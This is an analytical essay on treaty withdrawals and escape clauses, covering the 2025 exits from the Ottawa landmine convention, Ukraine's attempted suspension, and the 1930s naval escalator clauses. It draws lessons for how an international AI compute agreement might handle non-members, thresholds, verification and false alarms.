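The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans its members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. By late 2025 it had 166 members, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Russia, China and the United States never joined. A state withdrawing from the convention must explain its reasons in full but, unlike a state leaving the NPT, need not claim that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

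Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the convention that bans these mines. Estonia passed its withdrawal act on 4 June (Estonia, 2025). The three Baltic states notified the UN Secretary-General of their withdrawal on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. After six months' notice, the Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

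Lithuania gave the fullest argument about a non-member. In its notice, the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025), it observed that Ukraine belonged to the convention and that Russia, which did not, had mined Ukrainian territory. Membership therefore gave no protection against mines. Lithuania also said that mines would help its army restrict an invader's movement, strengthen other barriers and wear down enemy troops. Poland complained of unequal restraint, writing in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025) that hostile states could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Two months earlier, it had told the other members that "Effective disarmament cannot be one-sided".

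The other three states emphasised different points in their notices. Estonia, in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), called its exit a limited and proportionate response to an acute threat, and wanted the widest possible freedom of action. Latvia had finished destroying its mines in 2010, but in the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025) it said that no alternative could replace what they added to its defences. Finland's short explanation in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025) mentions a worse security situation and the need to prepare for a long, large-scale war, but does not name Russia.

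Lithuania joined the convention in 2003, Estonia in 2004, Latvia in 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012, all knowing that Russia was outside it. The five governments later came to think Russia was more likely to attack them, although it had not recently acquired any new weapon. A clause with a technical trigger, such as a new weapon or a larger stockpile, would not have covered this change. An AI agreement could face the same difficulty if a non-member's capabilities stayed level while its intentions grew more threatening.

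The other members objected but did not dispute the right to leave. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) counts at least 22 that expressed deep concern. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), from the members' annual meeting that December, noted the withdrawals "with regret" and acknowledged that the five had exercised their national sovereignty under the withdrawal article. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which had pushed for the treaty in the 1990s, accepted that the security concerns were real but argued in its *ICBL Statement on Universalization* (2025) that mines would not solve them and would endanger the people they were supposed to protect.

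At least three of the five, Finland, Lithuania and Poland, plan to begin producing mines, according to Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Lithuania's defence ministry had said before the exit that it would open official talks on buying or making mines once the withdrawal took effect, according to The Baltic Times' *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025). No larger group of states has followed so far. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, the first to do so since 2017, and Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) puts the membership at 162 in December 2026.

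### Ukraine tries to suspend the convention

Ukraine had the strongest reason to leave the convention but was the only state that could not, because it was at war. Under Article 20, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the departing state is then engaged in an armed conflict, it doesn't take effect until the conflict ends. The ban is meant to protect civilians in wartime, so it would be of little use if governments could drop it once fighting started. The Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners, the wounded and civilians, have a similar rule.

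President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention on landmines on 29 June 2025. In mid-July parliament voted instead to suspend Ukraine's participation, with 299 votes in favour, as Xinhua's *Ukraine suspends participation in Ottawa Convention on landmine ban* (2025) reported. The state news agency Ukrinform cited the "asymmetric conditions" created by Russia's absence from the treaty as one reason. In a one-sentence official notice, the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), the government announced that it had decided to suspend the Ottawa Convention as of 17 July "in accordance with" the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, without naming an article.

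Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) identifies the article Ukraine relied on as Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on fundamental change of circumstances, and argues that it does not apply to armed conflict. The Vienna Convention leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty. Even if Article 62 applied, Ukraine would have to show that the change was unforeseen, and the Mine Ban Treaty's drafters plainly foresaw war because they included a special rule for states at war. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty also promise never to use mines "under any circumstances" and may not attach reservations. The paper argues that a suspension could amount to a forbidden reservation.

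The negotiating history further weakens Ukraine's case. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, one 1997 proposal would have allowed a temporary exception, on national security grounds, for conflicts with a non-member or an armed group. The overwhelming majority of negotiating states rejected this proposal, which was very close to the escape clause Ukraine wanted.

The main argument for Ukraine's withdrawal is national survival. An official statement, reproduced in EMPR's *Ukraine Withdraws from Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, described Russia's mass use of mines as an "asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" and called withdrawal necessary to preserve Ukraine as an independent state. Many governments that support Ukraine would find this hard to dismiss. However, it is an argument about what the law should allow, which the members had already settled in 1997.

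Belgium, Austria and Switzerland filed formal objections on 17 October 2025. Norway followed three days later and Colombia on 4 December, during the annual meeting. Ireland objected to Ukraine directly. The campaigners wanted the meeting to say that the convention prohibits suspension, because saying only that it doesn't provide for suspension would leave room for another attempt. They largely succeeded. After negotiations that NPA's *States Parties Affirm* describes as challenging, the members agreed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They invited Ukraine to continue a cooperative dialogue and imposed no penalty.

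The finding had little visible effect on Ukraine, which still claimed in December 2026 that its obligations were suspended, according to Global Rift. Ukraine may have been breaking those obligations earlier. The United States sent it anti-personnel mines in 2024, although members may not acquire them. UN News (2025) also reported indications of new mine use by Ukraine in 2024 and 2025, though the scale remained unclear.

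The wartime rule may also have hurried the other five. A member that expects an invasion must give notice at least six months beforehand, or it will remain bound until the war ends. None of the five gave this as a reason in its notice, but Ukraine's position made the danger obvious. If an AI agreement blocked withdrawal during a crisis, nervous members would have a similar incentive to leave while relations were calm. The argument for such a rule would be that some dangers are just as great when a rival accepts them too. Mines kill a country's own farmers whether or not the enemy also lays mines, and a government might believe that an uncontrollable AI system would threaten its builder as much as anyone else.

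### Why members tolerated some advances and not others

Military exposure distinguishes many of the states that left treaties from those that stayed. All five states that left the landmine convention border Russia, while most NPT members had little to fear from India or Pakistan. But Norway also borders Russia, and it stayed in the landmine convention and objected to Ukraine's suspension. Its border is short and lies in the far north, which may make mines less useful there than on the plains of Poland and Lithuania.

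Protection by allies has not always kept states in treaties. American guarantees helped to keep Japan and South Korea in the NPT, yet every state that left the landmine convention belonged to NATO. This may be because the two kinds of weapon serve different purposes. An ally's nuclear weapons can deter an attack on a country that has none, so they are a fair substitute for its own. Mines are meant to slow an invader until allied troops arrive. An AI agreement might therefore hold better if members could rely on an ally's models for protection, but at least one ally would need models good enough to share.

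The usefulness of the weapon also depends on what else the treaty allows. The test ban allowed underground testing, which was enough for both the United States and India. The INF Treaty allowed missiles launched from the sea and air. But the ABM Treaty banned the nationwide defence that the Bush administration wanted, and Latvia saw no replacement for mines. A treaty that only capped compute would resemble the test ban, because members could still respond to an advancing non-member by improving their algorithms. Scher and colleagues would restrict that research as well, which would make the limits more effective while they lasted but leave a worried member with fewer options short of leaving.

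The five states that left the landmine convention also faced little penalty. Friendly governments criticized them, whereas a state that left the NPT to build a bomb could expect sanctions and perhaps an attack. The light penalty may explain the landmine exits as well as the threat does, and these cases give no way to separate the two explanations.

The number of withdrawals also overstates the number of independent cases. The five landmine exits were responses to the same war, and four of the governments coordinated theirs, so they are closer to one case than five. The United States made both of the missile-treaty exits. John Bolton, a long-standing critic of arms control, held senior posts during each, and with different advisers the country might have stayed in one or both treaties. Stated reasons are not fully reliable either, because governments choose them partly for their legal and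 diplomatic effect. Pompeo's notice, for example, gives no indication that China mattered to the decision.

All these withdrawals took effect after six months' notice, two months longer than Finke proposes for AI, and none of the departing governments seems to have found the wait intolerable. But none of them was in a race that six months could decide. The record of withdrawals also omits governments that never joined a treaty because a rival would not. South Korea, for example, faces the North Korean army across a heavily mined border and has never belonged to the landmine convention.

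## What happened when a treaty named a non-member's act as the trigger?

Gromyko kept non-members out of the 1963 clause, but the naval treaties of 1930 and 1936 had covered them. Their drafters knew which powers were likely to stay outside and specified what members could do if those powers built more or larger warships. Members used the clauses several times between 1936 and 1938, which makes these treaties the closest precedent for an AI agreement whose limits depend on a non-member's behaviour. However, under Article 29 of the 1936 treaty, none of its provisions "shall constitute a precedent for any future treaty".

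### Britain keeps its old destroyers

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had five signatories, but only the United States, Britain (with its dominions) and Japan accepted limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy could not settle their rivalry in the Mediterranean and did not accept these limits, so for this purpose they were non-members. Britain would cap its fleet while two nearby powers built as they liked. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), the three members added Article 21 as an afterthought to deal with this problem. It soon became known as the escalator clause.

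Article 21, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, applied when new construction by an outside power had materially affected a member's security "in the opinion of that Party". The member had to tell the other two how much extra tonnage it needed, in which categories of ship, and why. It could then go ahead without waiting or asking for approval. The other two could make a proportionate increase in the same categories. American officials disagreed from the start about what this allowed, and nobody ever settled the question. The Secretary of the Navy thought that if another member added light cruisers, the United States could add heavy ones, but a leading admiral and a senator thought it could not.

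Britain decided early to use the clause. Davis reported from London in February 1936 that the British meant to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers on top of the 150,000 tons the treaty allowed (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, 1936). Without the clause, they would have had to scrap the surplus by 31 December, which was the deadline for meeting the limits and also the day they expired. The New Zealand Herald cited more than 70 submarines that outside powers in Europe had started or planned. It also described a shortage that had little to do with those submarines, since most British destroyers dated from 1917 to 1919 and only 27 new ones were due to replace 117 that were reaching the end of their prescribed service.

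Britain first tried to settle the matter through friendly negotiation. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, Cordell Hull, the American Secretary of State, answered that Article 21 would be preferable and reserved the right to keep a proportionate amount of American destroyers. Britain gave notice in July, according to the Auckland Star's *Over Age Warships* (1936). The United States then said it would "very reluctantly" keep 40,000 tons too.

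Japan's proportionate share came to about 28,000 tons, but it had only 11,059 tons of old destroyers to keep. It announced that it would make up most of the difference with 15,598 tons of submarines (*Old Naval Vessels*, Horowhenua Chronicle, 1936). Article 21 gave Japan no matching right to submarines, because Britain had claimed destroyers. Britain also had no surplus submarines to set against Japan's (*Japanese Navy*, Papers Past). Even so, a senior Foreign Office official told the American ambassador that the British did not find the practical consequences very alarming, since the boats were old (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*). Washington objected on principle, holding that Japan could keep the submarines only if Japan itself invoked Article 21 (*List of Papers*, U.S. State Department).

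In December Japan offered to invoke the clause, on the ground that national defence required it "in the present international situation". It did not identify any non-member's new ships. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that the United States accepted this and would not question Japan's right to be "the sole judge" of its own security, as long as Japan used the clause. The condition about non-members' construction had become a formality. Britain invoked the clause again on 24 December, for cruisers. Japan gave notice for its submarines on 28 December, and by the 30th the United States had claimed matching cruisers and submarines. The limits expired the next day.

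The clause did little military harm, since in the treaty's last days it had mostly let navies keep old ships they would otherwise have scrapped. But Britain's claim to 40,000 tons had led three navies to announce that they would keep nearly 107,000 tons between them, and two of those navies were watching each other in the Pacific. The New Zealand Herald complained that a legitimate safeguard had become "an instrument of disquiet". The matching right ensured that no member fell behind another, but it also spread a Mediterranean problem to the Pacific.

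### What the 1936 treaty allowed

Japan wanted the same upper limit for every navy and left the next London conference in January 1936 without getting it. On 25 March, the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty that limited the size and guns of each ship but no longer limited total tonnage. Italy stayed out for the time being. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told the Senate that the absence of Japan and Italy was regrettable but unavoidable. According to the U.S. State Department, Washington had told its delegates a month before the signing that it was willing to enter an agreement with Britain and France if the agreement had appropriate safeguard clauses. This is some evidence that escape clauses help bring members in, although the United States might have accepted weaker ones.

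Article 4(2) of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which NavWeaps reproduces in full, contains the treaty's simplest trigger. Battleships could carry guns of up to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington Treaty of 1922, an earlier agreement among the same five powers, failed to accept the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Everyone could observe whether a party had missed the deadline, so nobody had to invoke the provision or prove anything.

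Members could not start any cruiser above 8,000 tons, or with guns larger than 6.1 inches, before 1943. But under Article 6(2), a member that thought another power's cruiser construction had materially affected its security could go up to 10,000 tons, once it had told the other members what it intended and why. The others then gained the same right. Any power's construction could trigger the clause, even that of a member lawfully building a great many smaller cruisers.

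Article 25 covered a non-member that authorised, built or acquired a battleship, aircraft carrier or submarine above the treaty's limits. Including authorisation gave members years more warning than waiting for a launch, but a decision to build is easier to hide than a ship. A member that wanted to respond had to give notice of the exact departures it proposed and its reasons. The members would then consult and try to minimise the departures. Three months after the first notice, each member could exceed the limits for the rest of the treaty's term, unless they agreed otherwise.

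Under the treaty's text, members needed an agreement to keep some limit in place, and if the talks failed, each was free to depart from the limits. A government that wanted no limit could therefore get that result by rejecting every compromise for three months, which gave the United States a strong bargaining position in 1938. Navy General Board, in a history of British battleships, reverses the rule, describing it as a right to depart if the signatories could all agree.

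### Britain orders its guns too early

The gun clause required no evidence, but nobody could be sure of the outcome before the deadline. Britain had pressed for 14-inch guns, largely to save money, but the Admiralty hoped that Japan's refusal would let it put 16-inch guns on the battleships in its 1937 programme. According to Navy General Board, the Admiralty had to order the guns for those ships by late 1936.

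Japan had already said in July 1936 that it did not intend to join the treaty under present conditions. Washington asked the British whether that settled the question of gun size. According to the U.S. State Department's summary, the British view was that nobody could presume Japan had refused the 14-inch limit unless it said so before the deadline. In December Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, concluded that only a formal and direct inquiry would get an answer. By then the Admiralty could wait no longer, and it ordered 14-inch guns for three more battleships like the two in its previous programme.

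Early in 1937, Britain prepared a last appeal to Japan. Hull reported in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* that the British ambassador would say all the other main naval powers had agreed to limit battleship guns to 14 inches. The ambassador would also ask Japan to do nothing that would make others invoke the escalator clause "and so bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". Japan refused, and the limit rose to 16 inches. The United States, working to a later schedule, switched its North Carolina class to 16-inch guns, while Britain's five new battleships kept 14-inch guns.

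So the government that had argued for the lower limit was the one that ended up observing it. An automatic trigger protects a member only if the member can still act when the trigger goes off. A member that had to order AI chips a year ahead could face the same problem.

### No convincing evidence

On 7 February 1938 Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, told Parliament of "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building, or meant to build, battleships and cruisers above the treaty's limits. Hansard (1938) records that Britain, France and the United States had approached Tokyo two days earlier. The three governments said they would resume their freedom of action unless Japan gave explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons, but one member of Parliament asked about ships of 43,000 tons, and Time reported 46,000.

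Japan's reply of 12 February declined to give the information or to discuss limits on the size of ships and guns. As a non-member, Japan had no duty to do either. Two days earlier, a Japanese spokesman had said that answering would bind Japan to limits it had rejected, but that others would use its silence as a pretext to expand, according to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The formal reply added that withholding information did not logically imply that Japan was building forbidden ships. Naval circles in Tokyo later said that a country with a weaker navy needed secrecy, according to *Navy Strength*, also in Papers Past. These arguments were reasonable, and a government that was building nothing unusual might also have refused.

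American officials disagreed about how to proceed. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records the positions of the Navy and of Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in 1936. The Navy wanted to act alone under Article 25 and free itself from the limits on every type of ship. Davis wanted to act with Britain, and only for the types that the United States was going to build. He also thought that Washington could not certify that Japan had authorised or started such ships, and preferred Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances. Article 26 required no proof about any particular ship, but it only let a member change its building programme for the current year, whereas Article 25 would lift the limits on size and guns until the end of 1942.

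In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Hull (1938) admitted on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a non-member's ship above the limits, and that using Article 25 was open to serious objection. President Roosevelt approved the telegram. Later that month, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull agreed to use Article 25, though he still thought the legal position weaker. To cover the gap in evidence, he suggested stating in the formal notices that Japan's refusal to answer left the members "no alternative" but to accept the reports. He also hinted that the United States might act independently if the others dragged out the talks.

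Britain and the United States gave notice on those grounds on 31 March. Their inference was correct, since Japan had laid the keel of the battleship Yamato in November 1937 and started a sister ship, Musashi, two days before the notices. Yamato had 18-inch guns and displaced about 64,000 tons by the treaty's measure, which excluded fuel. Navy General Board gives more than 69,000 tons, which is closer to the ship's weight with fuel aboard. The two governments had expected at least 43,000 tons. The highest press estimate was 46,000, which may have been based partly on reports in Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers* that Japan had tested model hulls of that size.

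The members were right that Japan had crossed the 35,000-ton threshold but badly wrong about how far it had gone. Every rumoured figure was high enough to trigger the clause, but the error mattered for the response because the members were about to choose a new limit for ships that would have to fight Yamato.

The trigger in Article 25 was a fact about ships, whereas the 1930 clause had relied on a member's opinion of its own security. But the drafters appointed nobody to establish that fact. In 1938 members judged it for themselves from rumours and Japan's refusal to answer, and no other member challenged them. The limits would have lifted even if Japan had refused only as a bluff or out of pride.

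### Three months to find a new limit

France did not join in the notices. In *The French Minister for Foreign Affairs (Paul-Boncour) to the American Ambassador*, it promised to keep to the old limits as long as no continental European power exceeded them. German and Italian battleships were a more immediate danger to France than Japan's. When the members met in London on 12 April, the French delegate said that having no new limit would encourage continental navies to build bigger ships, and might eventually affect smaller types as well.

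*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that the British also wanted a numerical limit and thought any reasonable one, even a high one, was better than none. Britain's separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union contained the same limits and would require it to announce definite plans. Admiral Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, presided over the meeting and pointed out that the wording of Article 25 had come from the American delegation.

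In March Hull had written that the United States had "no intention whatsoever" of fixing an upper limit at any time during the life of the treaty. On 3 May he told London that the United States could accept a limit of 45,000 tons at the lowest, and would stay with 16-inch guns. The British pressed for about 40,000 tons, partly because a 45,000-ton ship built to their requirements would be too wide for their home dockyards. Hull replied that Washington had agreed to a limit largely because of British arguments. He said the British could now accept 45,000 tons, or each power could keep its complete freedom.

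The treaty counted a month as thirty days, so the three months that began on 31 March ended on 29 June. On 30 June, the United States, Britain and France signed a protocol setting the limit at 45,000 tons, and Germany signed a matching protocol with Britain. According to Hansard, the British government told Parliament that the figure was higher than it had wanted and that it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the present. The Soviet Union followed on 6 July, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Anglo-Soviet Agreement of 17 July 1937 for the Limitation* (1938). Italy acceded to the main protocol in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936 for the Limitation* (1938).

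### A shared limit or a licence to race

One can read the episode as a success for the clause. After the three months, every member could have ignored the limits on battleships, aircraft carriers and submarines, but they raised only the maximum size of a battleship. Britain had warned in 1937 that invoking the clause would bring down the whole system. Instead, the system survived and Italy joined it. Washington also changed its position considerably in a few weeks, and said it did so because of what the British told it during talks that the treaty required.

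The other reading is that the members had agreed to an arms race and called it a limit. Japan was not bound by the treaty and was building ships more than 40% larger than the new maximum. The United States had picked that maximum after studying its own needs, and had been considering bigger ships before anyone questioned Japan. According to Navy General Board, the US Navy was already considering a faster class of battleship in late 1937, because the ships it had just designed for the 35,000-ton limit seemed too slow. When Japan stayed silent, the United States could lawfully build the ships its admirals wanted.

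But the clause did not start the race. Japan had already been working on Yamato for five months when Japanese naval circles said in April 1938 that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the Americans did. Promises without an escape clause did no better. In 1935 Germany had offered to keep its fleet at 35% of Britain's "in all circumstances", whatever third powers built, according to a document that the U.S. State Department published. Hitler renounced the resulting agreement in April 1939. Germany had also accepted the 35,000-ton limit in 1937 while building the Bismarck, which displaced about 41,000 tons. The British found such cheating hard to challenge because they needed solid evidence to accuse a government of breaking its word, and they had none. Germany was preparing for war and would probably have broken any kind of promise, so we can learn little about clauses in general from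 this comparison. It does show that members of a naval agreement could exceed its limits as secretly as a non-member could.

The 1936 treaty had no ordinary right of withdrawal and was to last until the end of 1942. Without Article 25, the United States would have had to break the treaty, read Article 26 too broadly, or face Yamato with 35,000-ton ships. Hull's readiness to act alone suggests that the United States would not have settled for the smaller ships. Article 25 added three months of talks, but this delay did the members little harm because a battleship took years to build, and Yamato did not enter service until December 1941.

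It is harder to tell whether the new limit made any ship smaller. The US Navy's first sketches for the faster class, in early 1938, were for ships of just over 49,000 tons, and the Iowa class that followed was designed to 45,000. Britain designed its next battleships at about 40,500 tons, close to the size it had told Parliament, but its dockyards might have kept them to that size anyway. Britain laid down two of them in the summer of 1939, renounced the treaty when war came in September, and never finished either ship.

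## Could limits lift automatically when a non-member crosses a threshold?

In 1938 three governments inferred from rumours and silence that Japan was building oversized battleships, then spent three months negotiating their response. If an AI agreement's limits lifted automatically when a non-member crossed a threshold, no member would have to accuse anyone or persuade the others to respond. The drafters would have to decide beforehand what counts as crossing the threshold, who establishes that it has happened, and how much of the agreement lapses. The triggers that are easiest to check are often poor measures of danger. Finke describes the same trade-off between accuracy and verifiability in conditions for relaxing an AI agreement once the risks have fallen.

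### What members could see from outside

A training run above the cap is the obvious trigger, because the agreement already measures its limits in FLOP. But members can only estimate how many chips a building holds and calculate the largest run those chips could have completed. Under a low cap, that figure is nearly useless, because a non-member with a campus like Huawei's in Inner Mongolia could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, or in less than a day if the lowest estimate of its chips is right. Members would need to know whether anyone on the campus is training a model or only running finished ones. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to tell, and a non-member would be unlikely to let them in.

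The number of chips a non-member holds would be an easier trigger to check. Scher and colleagues list ways to find chips, including supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They also list mandatory reporting and challenge inspections, but non-members have not agreed to these.

The harder problem is deciding how many chips a non-member must own before the limits lift. About 770 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 30 days, and at 2025 prices they would cost roughly $24 million. Several non-members would probably own that many on the day the agreement took effect, so the limits would lapse immediately. A 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days would take about 26,000 H100s, which would cost about $800 million. A purchase of that size is difficult to hide, and it would give members some warning because the buyer would still have to house and power the chips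 before training anything. However, the limits would also lift if a non-member bought the chips only to run existing models for its hospitals and ministries.

Tested capability comes closest to what members fear. If the non-member sells access to its model or publishes the weights, anyone can test it. But OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. Outsiders' tests would therefore tend to understate the danger, and a non-member could avoid the trigger by keeping its best model secret.

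Even a developer with full access to its own model can take weeks to decide whether it has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. It did not conclude that Astra had reached the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. In November, OpenAI suggested that developers could also use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help judge when a model reaches a threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the first cutoff. Perplexity would also be of limited use against a secretive non-member, because calculating it requires the probabilities that the model assigns to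 each piece of text.

A non-member's refusal to answer questions is the easiest trigger to verify. Japan's refusal in 1938 correctly indicated that it had crossed the threshold, but many governments would refuse without having crossed it.

Stolen weights would probably set off none of these triggers, except a capability test if the thief let others use the model. The victim has already trained the model in its own data centre, so no large training run takes place in the thief's territory, and running the model takes far fewer chips than any workable chip threshold. Members would have to rely on intelligence, signs of a break-in, or suspicious similarities between two models' answers. They could not count on preventing the theft either, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still assigns protection against the world's best-resourced attackers to "moonshot" research projects.

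The theft of a model probably should not lift the limits at all. The thief draws level with the member it robbed, but it would probably need many more chips to go much further, and a trigger based on chips might catch that. If members responded by training stronger models, they would give thieves something better to steal. Members would have more reason to improve their security and their defences against whatever the stolen model can do.

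### Who decides that it happened

The naval treaties of the 1930s left each member to judge for itself whether a non-member had triggered the clause. This is quick, but it lets a government leave whenever it chooses to accept an unconfirmed report. A vote of the members would be slower, and any state with a veto could keep the others bound. Neither arrangement is really automatic, because both depend on governments' judgment.

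The alternative is for a technical body to publish a finding that a non-member has crossed the threshold, after which the limits lapse without a vote. The body would have trouble getting evidence, because it would have no intelligence agency of its own and governments dislike revealing how their agencies learned something. If it accepted secret intelligence from one member, the others would have to trust that member. It could instead rely on commercial satellite images, customs data and company records, which everyone can inspect, but it would miss whatever only an intelligence agency can find.

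It also matters what the body is asked to decide. Finke considers a council of experts that would judge whether AI had become safe enough to relax an agreement, and warns that governments may weigh the risks differently and resent its verdict as a loss of sovereignty. A body asked only whether a state holds more than 26,000 H100s would leave less room for such disagreements, because the members would already have argued about the risks when they chose that number.

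### How often an alarm would be wrong

Suppose a non-member has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold in any one year. Monitoring detects 80% of crossings and gives a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. These numbers are invented, but they describe a fairly good system. Over 1,000 such years, the non-member crosses in 50, and monitoring detects 40 of those crossings. It also gives 95 false alarms in the other 950 years. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are therefore correct. Most are false because years without a crossing far outnumber years with one.

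A second source helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. When the agreement requires alarms from both, real crossings produce 32 joint alarms in 1,000 years and mistakes produce only 9.5, so a joint alarm is right 77% of the time. However, the members now miss 18 crossings out of 50, where one source alone would miss ten. The table compares four rules, assuming that every source is equally good and that every year carries the same risk. Its last column gives the chance that a false alarm is the first to lift the limits within ten years.

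| Rule for lifting the limits | Crossings caught | Alarms that are right | Lifted by mistake within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 80% | 30% | 54% |
| Either of two sources | 96% | 21% | 73% |
| Both of two sources | 64% | 77% | 8% |
| Any two of three sources | 90% | 63% | 19% |

With three sources, members can require two to agree and still catch more crossings than they would with one. But independent sources are hard to find. If the second source repeated half of the first one's false alarms, a joint alarm would be right only 40% of the time. Satellite images and electricity data can give the same false alarm, because a building full of ordinary servers would look like an AI data centre in both. Customs records of chip sales would show the difference, but they would omit smuggled chips.

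Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence agencies were confident that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. A presidential commission later found that this judgement rested almost entirely on one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. Many official documents repeated the claim, which made it look better supported than it was. If an AI agreement counted each member's intelligence assessment as a separate source, members who shared reports could make the same error.

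The result also depends on how likely a crossing was to begin with. If the yearly chance is 20% instead of 5%, an alarm from one source is right 67% of the time. Two members who agree on the quality of the monitoring could therefore still disagree about an alarm, if one thinks the non-member was close to the threshold and the other thinks it was years away. They would learn very little from a non-member's refusal to answer. If 95% of states that had crossed refused, and 70% of those that had not crossed did too, a refusal would raise the estimated chance of a crossing from 5% to just under 7%.

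Whether a 30% chance that an alarm is real is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. One source gives 95 false alarms for every 40 real ones, so lifting the limits at once makes sense only if staying bound through a real crossing is at least 2.4 times as harmful as lifting them on a false alarm. A government that sees AI mainly as a military contest might accept those odds, but one that fears losing control of AI itself would not. It would also argue that racing to catch up is dangerous even when the alarm is real.

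### Who might fake an alarm or provoke one

A member that regretted the agreement could exaggerate its intelligence about a non-member, or let smugglers supply that non-member with chips until it really did cross the threshold. Better monitoring would then only confirm the crossing. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work towards meeting any condition that relaxes the limits, whatever its purpose. Those companies would also hold much of the evidence, such as records of a break-in or of suspicious queries to their models. Finke also mentions the opposite danger, that someone may try to keep an agreement in place after it should have ended. Under an automatic clause, a member that wanted to keep the limits might hide evidence of a real crossing.

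A non-member might want members to believe it has crossed the threshold. Saddam Hussein let Iran believe that he might still have forbidden weapons, because he thought the doubt protected him. A government could do the same for AI by building large halls with rooftop cooling units but few chips inside. It might also want the members to resume training, because a state that advances by copying other countries' models can advance further when those models improve.

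Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on fundamental change of circumstances, does not let a state invoke a change that resulted from its own breach. An AI agreement could likewise stop a member from benefiting from an alarm it had caused by fraud. But this rule would work poorly with automatic suspension, because no state invokes the clause and the limits lapse for everyone, including members that had no part in the fraud. The drafters could let a member challenge an alarm before it takes effect, though this would add some delay.

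### How much should lift

Lifting every limit at once is easy to draft and avoids disputes about how much to lift. But one non-member's training run could then release every member from every duty, including duties that have little to do with that run. The agreement could instead raise the cap just enough for members to match the non-member. Finke imagines relaxing a compute cap in gradual steps when conditions improve, and the same mechanism could work when they get worse.

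To match a non-member's training run, members must estimate how much compute it used. Suppose they can only narrow it to between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If they set their new limit at the top of that range, they may allow themselves four times what the non-member used, and if they set it at the bottom, they may get only a quarter. Worried governments would choose the top, and the non-member, seeing their new models, might then respond with a larger run.

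Members can lower a cap again after a false alarm, but they are unlikely to delete the models they trained in the meantime. Preparations are easier to reverse. An agreement could therefore let members order chips and prepare data centres after one source raises an alarm, but start training only after a second source confirms it. In the example above, if the second source never erred, about 70% of first alarms would end in idle equipment. Members might find it hard to leave that equipment unused, and their companies would certainly ask to use it.

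### The Hague rule that needed every belligerent

The gun clause in the 1936 naval treaty took effect without anyone invoking it, but it applied once, on a fixed date. The 1907 Hague Convention IV, which set out how armies must treat prisoners, civilians and occupied territory, had a rule that worked automatically in every conflict. Under Article 2, the convention applied only between parties, "and then only if all the belligerents are parties". If a single non-member joined the fighting, the convention no longer bound anybody in that war. The rule needed no investigation or vote, since anyone could look up who had ratified.

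The First World War began on 28 July 1914, when Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, which had signed the convention but never ratified it. Montenegro, which entered a few days later, had not ratified it either. Read literally, the convention therefore did not apply between Germany and France or between Germany and Britain, though all three had ratified it. The drafters had chosen a trigger that was easy to verify but had almost nothing to do with the danger, since Serbia's absence gave it no military advantage that the others needed to match.

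The governments mostly acted, or at least argued, as if the rules still applied. When Germany deported Belgian workers in 1916, it defended itself by citing the Hague rule that makes an occupier responsible for public order, though it could have replied that the convention was not in force. Lawyers could also rely on custom and on the 1899 version of the rules, which Serbia had ratified. The belligerents violated the rules on a large scale, but they rarely gave Article 2 as the reason, so the clause probably did less damage than its wording allowed. It seems that a limit can lapse legally and still matter if governments want their enemies to keep observing it.

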